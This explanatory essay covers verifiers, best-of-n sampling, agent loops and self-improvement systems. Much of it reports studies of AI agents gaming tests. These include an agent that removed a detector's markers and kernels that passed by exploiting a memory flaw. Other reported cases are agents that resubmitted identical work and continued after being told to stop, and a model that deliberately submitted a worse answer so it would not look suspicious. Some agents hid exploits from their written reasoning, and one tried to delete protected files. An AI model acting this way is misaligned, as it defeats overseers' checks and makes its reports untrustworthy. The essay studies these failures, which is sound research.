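Most verifiers are less reliable than Lean. Tests are the usual verifier for code, and they rarely cover every case. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the consequences by having models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The benchmark's original tests served as the verifier. A program counted as correct only if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. It failed the larger set but passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers.

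A wrapper that samples programs until one passes the verifier can't be more accurate than the share of passing programs that are correct, no matter how many it samples. For several weaker models, this limit was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a program that draws *N* answers to a task and submits a random one of those that the verifier accepts. Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are correct, τ the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then *a* = τ*p* is the chance that a draw is both correct and accepted, and *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of submitting a correct answer is

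$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

The part in parentheses is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, and *a*/*s* is the chance that an accepted answer is correct. As *N* grows, the part in parentheses approaches 1, so the chance of success approaches *a*/*s*.

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Then *a* = 0.045, *s* = 0.0925, and the ceiling is about 49%. Even a verifier this accurate accepts slightly more wrong answers than correct ones, because the model writes 19 wrong answers for every correct one.

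| Draws | At least one draw is correct | Program submits a correct answer | Program submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% | 51% |
| 100 | 99% | 49% | 51% |

False acceptances matter far more here than false rejections, because accepting a wrong answer ends the search, while rejecting a correct one only leads to more draws. If the verifier accepted every correct answer, the ceiling would rise only to 51%. If it accepted 1% of wrong answers instead of 5%, the ceiling would rise to 83%.

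### Why the best number of attempts can be small

In this formula, success on a task levels off as the number of draws grows. It never falls, because all accepted answers get the same score, whereas with a reward model it can fall. More draws can still do harm if a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

Stroebl and colleagues tested this by giving a correct program a value of 1, a wrong program that passes a value of −*C*, and no program a value of 0. On any one task, more draws then help only if the ceiling is above *C*/(1 + *C*). With *C* = 4, more than 80% of the accepted programs must be correct. The models usually solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. With *C* = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computation was free. When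 *C* was high enough, the best limit was zero.

The best number of attempts was often below 10, but it varied. For some model families, such as Code Llama, the share of wrong submissions rose much more slowly with extra attempts, and the best number was far higher when errors carried a small penalty. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. People wrote the tests in this study, and the researchers expected that tests written by a language model might do worse.

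A stronger model's accepted programs can be more reliable even though its wrong programs pass the tests more often. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing HumanEval's original tests ranged from 1.5% for an early open model to 31% for GPT-4o, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But stronger models also write fewer wrong programs. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 97% of its accepted programs are correct (assuming that all correct programs pass). If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, the figure is 88%. Because the verifier's error rates depend on the model, a developer who changes the model has to measure them again.

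Asking several judges doesn't reliably remove the errors. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition math problems, each judged by eight language models. For a third of these answers, at least six of the eight models accepted the answer as correct. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges barely changed the success rate on these problems. On a set of graduate-level science questions, where the judges shared fewer mistakes, the same vote raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points at 64 draws.

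A verifier can also reject correct solutions. An AI agent fixed 32.5% of a set of real software issues when it made one attempt at each. When a language model screened those attempts, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt.

A solution can pass a check against the known answer and still contain errors in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues had people read math solutions with correct final answers and found that many contained miscalculations, unjustified assumptions or missing steps. The gap between the automatic and human scores persisted as the number of samples grew, both for best-of-n and for the two kinds of tree search they tried. They did not test models trained to reason at length, which may make fewer such errors.

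### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

A pass/fail test judges each finished answer once, but a verifier that guides a tree search has to be right at every step. If the verifier has a 95% chance of keeping at least one workable draft at each step, the chance that one survives 20 steps is 36%. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

Yu, Li and Wang compared beam search with plain repeated sampling. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on grade-school problems from GSM8K and harder competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Beam search drew eight candidates for each path it kept, over at most 10 steps on GSM8K and 30 on MATH. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one finished solution was correct.

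With one finished solution per problem, beam search was clearly better. On GSM8K, it led by over 20 percentage points when guided by a process reward model. The lead disappeared by 16 solutions, and at 32 beam search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, beam search with an outcome value model fell behind at four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. Beam search did worse with more solutions even though it generated roughly eight times as much text for each finished solution.

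The main cause was that the verifier discarded every workable draft, meaning an unfinished solution that could still lead to the right answer. The researchers identified workable drafts by completing unfinished solutions many times. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome value model, workable drafts existed at some step and the program kept none. This happened most often when few drafts were workable, which is when guidance would help most. Plain sampling avoids the problem because no verifier can discard a solution before it is finished.

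The comparison counts a problem as solved if any solution is correct, which makes sense when an exact checker can pick out the right one at the end. Without such a checker, a user who needs a single answer faces the verifier's mistakes under plain sampling too, so the experiments don't show that plain sampling would give that user better final answers. They do suggest using an unreliable verifier less strictly. Choosing drafts at random, with a preference for high scores, made the program up to 12 percentage points more likely to keep a workable one.

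Newer verifiers make fewer mistakes. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier called ThinkPRM to write out its reasoning about each step before judging it. ThinkPRM learned from about 8,000 step labels, compared with 712,000 for a standard verifier. Beam search on 100 MATH problems scored about 5 points higher with ThinkPRM than with the standard verifier. On physics questions, which neither verifier had trained on, the standard verifier's results dropped sharply at 32 samples, and ThinkPRM was 8 points ahead.

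ThinkPRM still tends to give scores near 0 or 1, and once it has judged one step wrong, it is more likely to reject the steps that follow. This second bias is especially risky in tree search, where one early misjudgment can eliminate a whole branch. The main beam-search results compare verifiers with each other, not with plain sampling. Better verifiers probably delay the point at which guided search falls behind plain sampling, but these results don't show that they prevent it.

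### Searching over text and searching over consequences

Tree search can be extremely strong without being directed at outcomes in the outside world. AlphaProof runs tactics and examines the resulting proof states, but those states exist only inside Lean, and a valid proof stays valid whatever happens outside it. A process reward model that checks algebra also evaluates only text. An outcome value model predicts the future, but only whether continuing the text will lead to the right answer.

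The same algorithm searches over consequences if the scorer measures them. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists both pure mathematics and data-center scheduling among AlphaEvolve's applications. The scoring function for a cap set counts points, but one for a scheduling program has to estimate how well a data center would run with it. That estimate can go out of date when the workload changes.

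The kettle seller can measure sales only after sending a complete email, so tree search has to rely on predictions of how well each unfinished draft would eventually sell. Errors in those predictions then influence 20 rounds of selection. To choose each step by its observed results, a program has to act in the world between steps.

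## How does an agent loop make a text predictor act for results in the world?

An agent loop acts in the world between steps, so the kettle seller's program can use real sales figures instead of predicting how customers will respond.

### One task, step by step

Researchers at METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describe a typical design in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). A program sends the model a prompt with a goal, such as setting up a Bitcoin wallet, and the kinds of action it can take. The model writes some reasoning and then an action. The program executes the action, for example by running a command or controlling a web browser, adds the reasoning, action and result to the prompt, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer or gets stuck repeating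 itself. If the history grows too long for the model to process, the program drops the oldest steps.

In symbols, the model draws its action at step *t* from

$$a_t \sim p(a \mid g, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

where *g* is the goal and each *o* is the observed result of the action before it. The distribution *p* is the one the model uses for any other text, and the loop doesn't change the model's weights. But the text that the model continues now includes facts about the world, some of which its own earlier actions caused.

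Suppose a shop's code for taking a percentage off a price contains a bug. One test checks that a 40-dollar kettle costs 36 dollars with 10% off, and another checks that a 25-dollar kettle costs 20 dollars with 20% off. The goal in the prompt is to make both tests pass.

| Step | The model's action | Result added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | Both fail: the code returns 30 and 5 |
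| 2 | Change "price − discount" to "price × discount / 100" and rerun | Both fail: the code returns 4 and 5 |
| 3 | Subtract that amount from the price and rerun | Both pass: the code returns 36 and 20 |
| 4 | Report that the code works | The loop ends |

A pure predictor could repair code this way if the prompt looked like a record of a competent programmer at work, because in such records a sensible repair usually follows a failed test. The goal is in the prompt and the error messages come from running the code, so the model doesn't need a goal of its own. If someone changed the prices that the tests expect, the same model would end up writing different code.

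### Selection without a ranking

The repair loop selects programs without comparing several and picking the best. It continues after a failure and stops after a success, so failed attempts don't become the final output. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of passing, five attempts succeed 41% of the time, the same rate as best-of-5 with a pass/fail verifier. Error messages can improve later attempts. If they raise the chances on those attempts to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the loop succeeds 85% of the time.

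KL divergence, the usual measure of selection, does not capture this improvement. Each action is an ordinary draw from the model given its current prompt, so the divergence from the base distribution is zero at every step. The results that the program adds to the prompt steer the model. Best-of-n sampling guarantees that no output becomes more than *n* times as likely, but for the same reason, that guarantee gives little protection here. After an error message, the most likely next step can be a repair that the model would otherwise write once in 1,000 attempts. The message could do the same for a loophole, such as code that returns 36 whenever the price is 40.

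A program can also select actions through memory, by saving those that worked and showing them to the model in later tasks, which makes similar actions more likely. The prompt can also include an instruction to increase a stated measure, such as sales. If the model is shown the last five kettle emails with their sales and told to write one that sells more, it can extend the trend even though the program compares no candidates.

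### From ReAct to Voyager

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) set out the basic pattern of alternating reasoning, actions and observations. They prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few human-written examples and left its weights unchanged. One test was ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The best of six ReAct prompts completed 71% of the tasks, and the average ReAct prompt completed 57%. The best prompt that had the model act without writing any reasoning completed 45%. A system trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task completed 37%.

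Both kinds of prompt ran in a loop, so this comparison measures only the value of written reasoning. A comparison on questions that require facts from Wikipedia shows the effect of observations. When the model reasoned without looking anything up, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the examined failures. With ReAct they accounted for none, although the model made more reasoning errors, including getting stuck in repetition.

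*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for ReAct's success, attributing the gains to how closely the prompt's examples resemble the task. It finds that even trivial changes, such as substituting synonyms, can hurt performance. This is roughly what one would expect from a model that continues a familiar kind of record.

Reflexion, by Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), added retries and a memory of past failures. After a failed attempt, the model writes a short lesson, and the program includes the most recent lessons (usually one to three) in the next attempt's prompt. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took a mug from a desk that had a lamp on it, walked to another desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It wrote itself a note to go to the first desk, and the second attempt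 succeeded. Within 12 rounds, the agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks.

Reflexion also raised GPT-4's success rate on the HumanEval programming problems from 80% to 91%. The model wrote its own tests, and the results depended heavily on how good those tests were. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion did slightly worse on MBPP than a single attempt by GPT-4 (77% against 80%).

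Shinn and colleagues also tested the agent with parts of the loop removed, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. A single attempt solved 60%. With lessons but no tests, the agent solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and made harmful edits. With tests but no lessons it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. Each difference is only four problems, but the results suggest that the loop needs both a way to detect failure and a way to use it.

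Agent loops reached a wide public in the spring of 2023. Fortune (2023) credits the first AutoGPT to the developer Toran Bruce Richards and says that in mid-April it and a similar program, BabyAGI, were only a few weeks old. AutoGPT takes a goal, divides it into subgoals and pursues each one in a loop like ReAct's. Loops of this generation weren't very competent. The METR team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models, and the agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks. One agent, assigned to get a consenting student's password with a fake email, researched a different person with the same name.

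Voyager, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), was more successful in a narrower world, the video game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposes a task that serves the overall goal of discovering as many different things as possible. It then writes a program to carry out the task. Voyager runs the program in the game and returns any errors to GPT-4 for another try. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager saves the program in a library for use in later tasks. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.

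In Minecraft, Voyager found 63 kinds of items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as its competitors. It needed an average of 6 rounds to make wooden tools, while AutoGPT needed 92 with the same underlying model. The researchers had to adapt AutoGPT to the game themselves, so the comparison may favor Voyager. Their ablations, which change one part of Voyager at a time, are better evidence that the design of the loop matters.

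| Change to Voyager | Effect on items discovered |
|---|---|
| Random tasks instead of ones GPT-4 proposes | 93% fewer |
| No check on whether a task succeeded | 73% fewer |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs instead of GPT-4 | About 82% fewer |
| No library of successful programs | Progress tends to level off later |

Removing the success check thus reduced performance nearly as much as switching to a much weaker model. AutoGPT, another agent, never made a compass by itself but succeeded in two of three attempts when the researchers gave it Voyager's library.

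### Coding and research loops in 2025 and 2026

These early systems used models that had not been trained to work in a loop. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the later spread of coding agents largely to reinforcement learning on the loop, where the model writes a program, sees the results and revises. Its own cheaper method records earlier attempts and trains the model to write the next program in the sequence. A model trained this way is no longer strictly a predictor. The method raised the success rate of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, from 32.3% to 38.5% on a set of programming problems. The training covered at most three rounds, but the model kept improving in longer loops.

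Some research loops, such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, use the same cycle to improve programs. Others use it to improve the agent itself. The agent proposes a change to its own instructions or code, scores the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps that version if it scores higher.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines how much of the measured progress in self-improvement loops is luck. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 70% and none of its rewrites change it. On a test of 100 tasks, chance alone typically moves the score by about 4.6 points in either direction. If the agent tries 20 rewrites with independent errors, the best will score about 79% on average, an apparent gain of 9 points even though the agent hasn't improved.

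The paper tested this by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scoring every version on 600 additional tasks. After the first rewrite, most proposals made the system worse, and scores were inflated by about as much as theory predicted. Using a larger test set to choose among versions led to bigger real gains on one of two benchmarks. Two rules that were more cautious about accepting changes did no better than accepting any version with a higher score.

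### When a score rises and something else gets worse

A lucky score wastes effort but doesn't necessarily do harm. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Erik Jones, Meena Jagadeesan and Jacob Steinhardt described a more worrying pattern in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In-context reward hacking means that a system gets better at its stated goal over successive rounds while causing more harm, with no change to the model's weights. Writing $R_h$ for helpfulness, $R_s$ for safety and $\tau_t$ for everything the system has done up to round *t*, it occurs when

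$$R_h(\tau_t) > R_h(\tau_1) \quad \text{and} \quad R_s(\tau_t) < R_s(\tau_1)$$

They found two versions of it. In the first, GPT-4 repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. Both engagement and toxicity rose. In the second, an agent based on GPT-3.5 changed its strategy instead of its text, and tried to delete protected files to complete its task.

In *LCO*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the tweet test with these two models and two open ones, and measured toxicity with an automatic rating tool. They also gave the models tasks with simulated tools, where mistakes could leak private data or lose money, and used GPT-4 to check for unsafe behavior.

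| Model | Runs in which tweets grew more toxic | Tool tasks with unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 33% |

If toxicity had changed at random, it would have increased in about half of the runs, so the result for GPT-3.5 is weak by this measure. But the average trend was upward for all four models, and chance is unlikely to explain any of these trends. The last column is harder to interpret because a rate of unsafe behavior doesn't show how much of it the loop caused. All four models were also old by 2026.

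Toxicity is a side effect outside the tweet-writing goal. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, a separate team, Pan, He and colleagues (2024), asked whether a loop can also fail at the goal itself. They had a language model edit each of 23 human-written college application essays over five rounds. The same model also scored every version from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Human raters with a humanities background scored the essays using the same written criteria, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

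With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. In one example from the paper, the judge first wrote that an essay lacked vivid sensory descriptions and gave its details a 5. The revision mostly reworded the same sentences, but the judge then praised its vivid sensory descriptions and gave the details an 8.

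The inflation came from the loop, not simply from using a model as the judge. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear only when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. Pan and colleagues suggest that two copies of one model with the same history come to misread the criteria in the same way. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and human scores for its essays were rising again by the later rounds.

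No essay draft was rejected in this experiment, so the scores rose without selection. Adding a selection step can improve the results, according to *Refine-n-Judge* (2025). When a model kept revising its answers and each revision replaced the last, the answers got longer, and ninth-round answers beat sixth-round ones only 40% of the time. Later answers consistently beat earlier ones when the program kept only the revisions that a judge preferred.

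A loop that brings in no new information from outside is often a weak optimizer. *RefineBench* (2025) found that even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, did not improve dramatically over several rounds of revising its own answers. Most models stopped after three or four rounds, although their answers were still inadequate.

### Newer models

Chen and colleagues tested whether coding models would abandon a correct program to satisfy a faulty test. In their main example, a model's first program passes all 16 hidden tests and both correct public tests, but fails two public tests whose expected answers are wrong. After the loop shows it one of these failures, the model changes its program to pass the faulty test, and the new version fails most of the hidden tests. Both open and commercial models sometimes did this, by writing the wrong answer directly into the code or by violating the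 problem's stated constraints. Training on examples with faulty tests reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it.

Memory can lead a model to keep using exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play text games repeatedly while remembering earlier games. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several wins and losses to find an exploit, but after using one they almost always did so again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never used an exploit in this setting, so the loop alone doesn't guarantee the behavior.

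*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop in which a change of wording raised the score that a judge model gave an agent for finding defects, although the agent's actual precision did not change. This closely resembles the essay result from two years earlier, but it occurred in a working engineering system.

### Is a goal in plain words harder to exploit?

Agent loops could plausibly avoid much of this trouble. The goal is written in ordinary language, so there may be no formula to exploit, and a model that understands the goal may also understand what the user left unsaid. If the goal is unclear, the agent can ask. People can also read the agent's reasoning as it works. Yao and colleagues show that a person can correct an agent by editing its written thoughts, and Shinn and colleagues suggest monitoring an agent's reflections before it uses a tool.

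The essay experiment tests the first part fairly directly, because the author, judge and human raters all used the same written criteria. Their scores still diverged. A word like "depth" is open to interpretation, and the author only had to satisfy the judge's interpretation. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation, which leave less to interpret. GPT-4's smaller gap is some evidence that models that understand the criteria better exploit them less. But understanding the goal may not be enough if the feedback contradicts it. In the faulty-test experiment, models followed the wrong test result even though the problem statement was correct.

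Plain language does make some problems easier to fix. Wan and colleagues had the model write three to five safety rules for the task before starting. This step alone cut the share of GPT-4's runs in which tweets grew more toxic from 76% to 42%. A general instruction to put safety first lowered GPT-4's share only to 70%, but it lowered Qwen2.5-72B's from 69% to 35%.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals that it exploited a flaw in its task, but not always. One agent in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* wrote in its reasoning that it had found the expected answer in a stored file. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found cases where the submitted code contained an exploit and the reasoning either omitted it or presented it as legitimate. The model could recognize such code as an exploit, yet justified it when evaluating its own work.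 Anyone supervising a coding agent therefore needs to check both its code and its reasoning.

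## When such a system exploits a test, is the wrapper or the model responsible?

When a coding agent submits code that exploits a test, the model may have made a mistake that happened to score well, and the wrapper kept it. Or the model may have worked out what the scorer checks and written code to pass those checks. Closing the loophole is enough in the first case, but in the second the model may find another loophole, in this wrapper or a different one.

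### Kernels that skipped the work

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Sakana AI built to speed up kernels, the small programs that do arithmetic on graphics chips. In each round, language models propose four new kernels, and the wrapper checks whether their output matches that of a trusted version. It then prompts the models for better kernels, showing them up to five correct ones ordered from slowest to fastest. On the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark, 186 of the resulting kernels were at least as fast as the standard versions. Their median speedup was 1.52x, but a few operations appeared to run at least 50 times faster.

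Some of the gains were false. A Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that several were bogus, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana then admitted that some kernels had got past the correctness check by exploiting a flaw in how the test program handled memory (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) explains that KernelBench ran the trusted kernel before the new one, so the new kernel could pass by picking up results the first had left in memory. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists doing nothing at all as one of the common ways kernels pass.

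*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Sakana's longer-term fix, a new benchmark that tests each kernel with several inputs and starting states so that it can't pass by fitting one case. Sakana also ran a newer version of its system on 200 of the old tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times across all 200, but 1.49 times after the researchers removed the tasks with known flaws. Some of the fake speedups were between 50 and 120 times.

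A kernel that does nothing could be the result of an accident. Omitting the step that writes the result to memory is an ordinary programming error, which a sound test would catch. Here the kernel could pass, and it would run faster than any kernel that did the computation. If one proposal in 200 contained such an error, a search through 40 proposals would find one in about 18% of tasks. The wrapper would then show the models this kernel as the best example so far, which makes copies more likely.

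### An agent that removed the detector's markers

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves coding agents by having them rewrite their own code. The language model's weights stay fixed, so only the wrapper changes. The program keeps an archive of agents, usually picks high-scoring ones to modify, and tests the new versions.

In one run, the researchers wanted to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from making up tool calls. When given very long prompts, the model sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and its result instead of using the tool. To detect this, they had the agent's code add special markers to the log at every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

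The maximum score was 2. Over 150 rounds, the best agent that didn't exploit the test reached 1.67, while another agent reached 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers the detector looked for without fixing the underlying fault. The saved code changes show which lines it replaced.

It is hard to say whether the model intended this. It had instructions to leave the markers alone, and it couldn't see the detector's code. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", which a programmer might make for tidiness. However, Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. Pure accidents shouldn't depend much on whether the model can read the checker, although code that an agent can see is also easier to break by accident. Hiding the checks therefore reduced the hacking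 but didn't eliminate it.

### Research agents in 2026

Many automated research loops follow a template from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes the template as a fixed evaluation file, a training file that the agent can edit, and written instructions to keep only changes that raise the score.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents more freedom. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

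That result came from chat preference data, which the team chose because it was hard to exploit. On math problems, the agents found that the most frequent answer was often correct, so they could label answers without using the weak model. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the language model that wrote them and worked out which groups contained more correct solutions. They also tried different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run) and kept the ones that scored best.

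The wrapper allowed unlimited submissions, which made the seed trick easier. A cap stopped the trick only when it was set at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully. Wen and colleagues instead held out the math and coding data to check whether methods found on the chat data worked elsewhere. The best method worked on both, and another worked on math but failed on code.

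Choosing the best of many seeds is best-of-n, but here the model decided to run it. The agents in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* also decided to run such a loop. A language model judged their work, and once they realized this, they resubmitted identical work in the hope of a higher score. If a judge accepts weak work 10% of the time, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 submissions is 88%. The agents continued after the researchers told them to stop. A lucky mistake can't explain this, because the work never changed.

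Other agents have broken the rules of a whole competition. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents in PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI can train other models, built training data around the test questions. Some submitted a model that someone else had already trained instead of the one they were assigned. The organizers audited their leaderboard again in response.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

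The most direct way to find out is to run the model without the search. Best-of-n can make an exploit at most *n* times as likely, so if best-of-10 returns an exploit half the time, the model must write one in at least 5% of single attempts. If the model alone wrote one in only one in 1,000 attempts, most of the responsibility would lie with the wrapper. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces a much higher figure from METR, which found reward hacking in 70% of runs even though the prompt asked for a solution without shortcuts. At that rate, a system doesn't need to search through many attempts to find an exploit.

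Researchers can also keep the wrapper fixed and change the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR did this, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model tested in METR's standard agent loop. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests.

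*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) kept the coding agent fixed and changed the search around it. Its 30 large programming tasks ranged from a small data parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and a hidden test might require both in one query. The study measured the gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests.

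The experiment compared three search strategies. The first revised a single program and returned the last version, the second returned the version with the best visible score, and the third used tree search. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three. If selection by the wrapper were the main cause, the gap should have been much smaller under the first strategy, which never chose among versions. The comparison doesn't remove the wrapper's influence entirely, because the agent still saw test results and revised its code in response.

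The search method mattered more for other agents. For Codex, the gap was largest when the program kept the version with the best visible score, and for OpenCode it was largest with tree search. More searching didn't reliably close the gap and often made the worst cases worse.

A gap can appear without cheating, because an honest programmer can also write parts that work separately but fail together, especially in a large program. But one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the test inputs, which is very hard to do by accident.

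*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that the share of optimizations that raised the visible score without a real improvement rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The search seems to find more exploits as it runs, but some tasks or models are probably much more prone to them than others. If every task had the same chance of an exploit at each step, and the loop kept every exploit, the 10-step figure would imply a share of about 95% after 100 steps. Having the agent criticize its own work lowered the rate by 17 to 19 points in some kernel tests but raised it in some other settings.

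A wrapper can also make exploits rarer. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a loop repeatedly rewrote the code around its agents and selected the versions with higher grades. The agents' rate of reward hacking fell over successive versions on kernel tasks that the loop hadn't used for selection. The researchers had kept the score that agents worked toward separate from the score that the loop used to select versions. They don't know which rewrites caused the fall.

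A model's written reasoning can show what it was trying to do. MIRI quotes a study by Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes contained an explicit justification in the reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case where Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A search that always keeps the highest-scoring solution wouldn't favor a deliberately worse one.

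A transcript with no reasoning about the grader (the program that scores the model's outputs) is weaker evidence about the model's role than one that has it. In tests of two versions of OpenAI's o3, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts, but actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

Some cases remain unresolved even after close investigation. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed incidents in which its outcome-trained models had pursued cybersecurity tests recklessly over long agent runs. It could not trace the behavior to a single root cause in training.

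### How search gets into the weights

The two explanations also overlap, because developers train models on the results of search. The simplest way is to train a model to imitate outputs that a scorer has selected, as Meta did for Llama 2. Højmark and colleagues used this method to build models that favor a known party. They instructed a model to please that party, such as the grader or the company's leadership, and kept only the attempts whose final action did so. They then removed the instruction, had the model rewrite its reasoning to match, and trained it on the result. The trained models mostly favored the chosen party without being told to, although the one meant to please users learned this less well.

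In expert iteration, a search finds better outputs than the model usually writes, the model learns to imitate them, and the next search starts from the improved model. Over time, the model can learn to do in one attempt what once took a long search. If the scorer accepts exploits, the model learns those too.

Suppose a fraction *e* of a model's attempts use an exploit and the rest are honest. If exploits pass the tests with probability $a_E$ and honest attempts with probability $a_H$, then after one round of filtering and perfect imitation the new fraction *e*′ satisfies

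$$\frac{e'}{1-e'} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{a_E}{a_H}$$

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts write the expected answers directly into the code, which always passes, and honest attempts pass half the time. One round of training on the attempts that pass raises the share of exploits to only 2%. If each round uses new problems and honest attempts don't become more reliable, the share reaches 56% after seven rounds and 91% after ten. No single round would look alarming, but by the end the model would exploit tests without any search around it. In practice, honest attempts usually improve, which slows or stops this growth.

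Reinforcement learning on verified results has a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two open models this way on coding tasks with unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files. *Aligning Autoresearch* points out that the verifiers in research loops provide the same kind of signal that developers use for this training. If nobody notices an exploit in a loop, the next model can therefore learn to use it.

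### Does training teach a model to follow the grader?

A model might learn particular exploits or a more general habit of doing whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this habit reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers want behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

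Their method changes what the model believes about the grader. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the developers prefer another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences are reversed. Both parties have to appear, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The measure of reward-seeking is

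$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the developers oppose it, and $p_2$ is how often the model uses it when those preferences are reversed. Each term is the logarithm of the odds. A positive result means the model's choices follow the grader's preference over the developers'.

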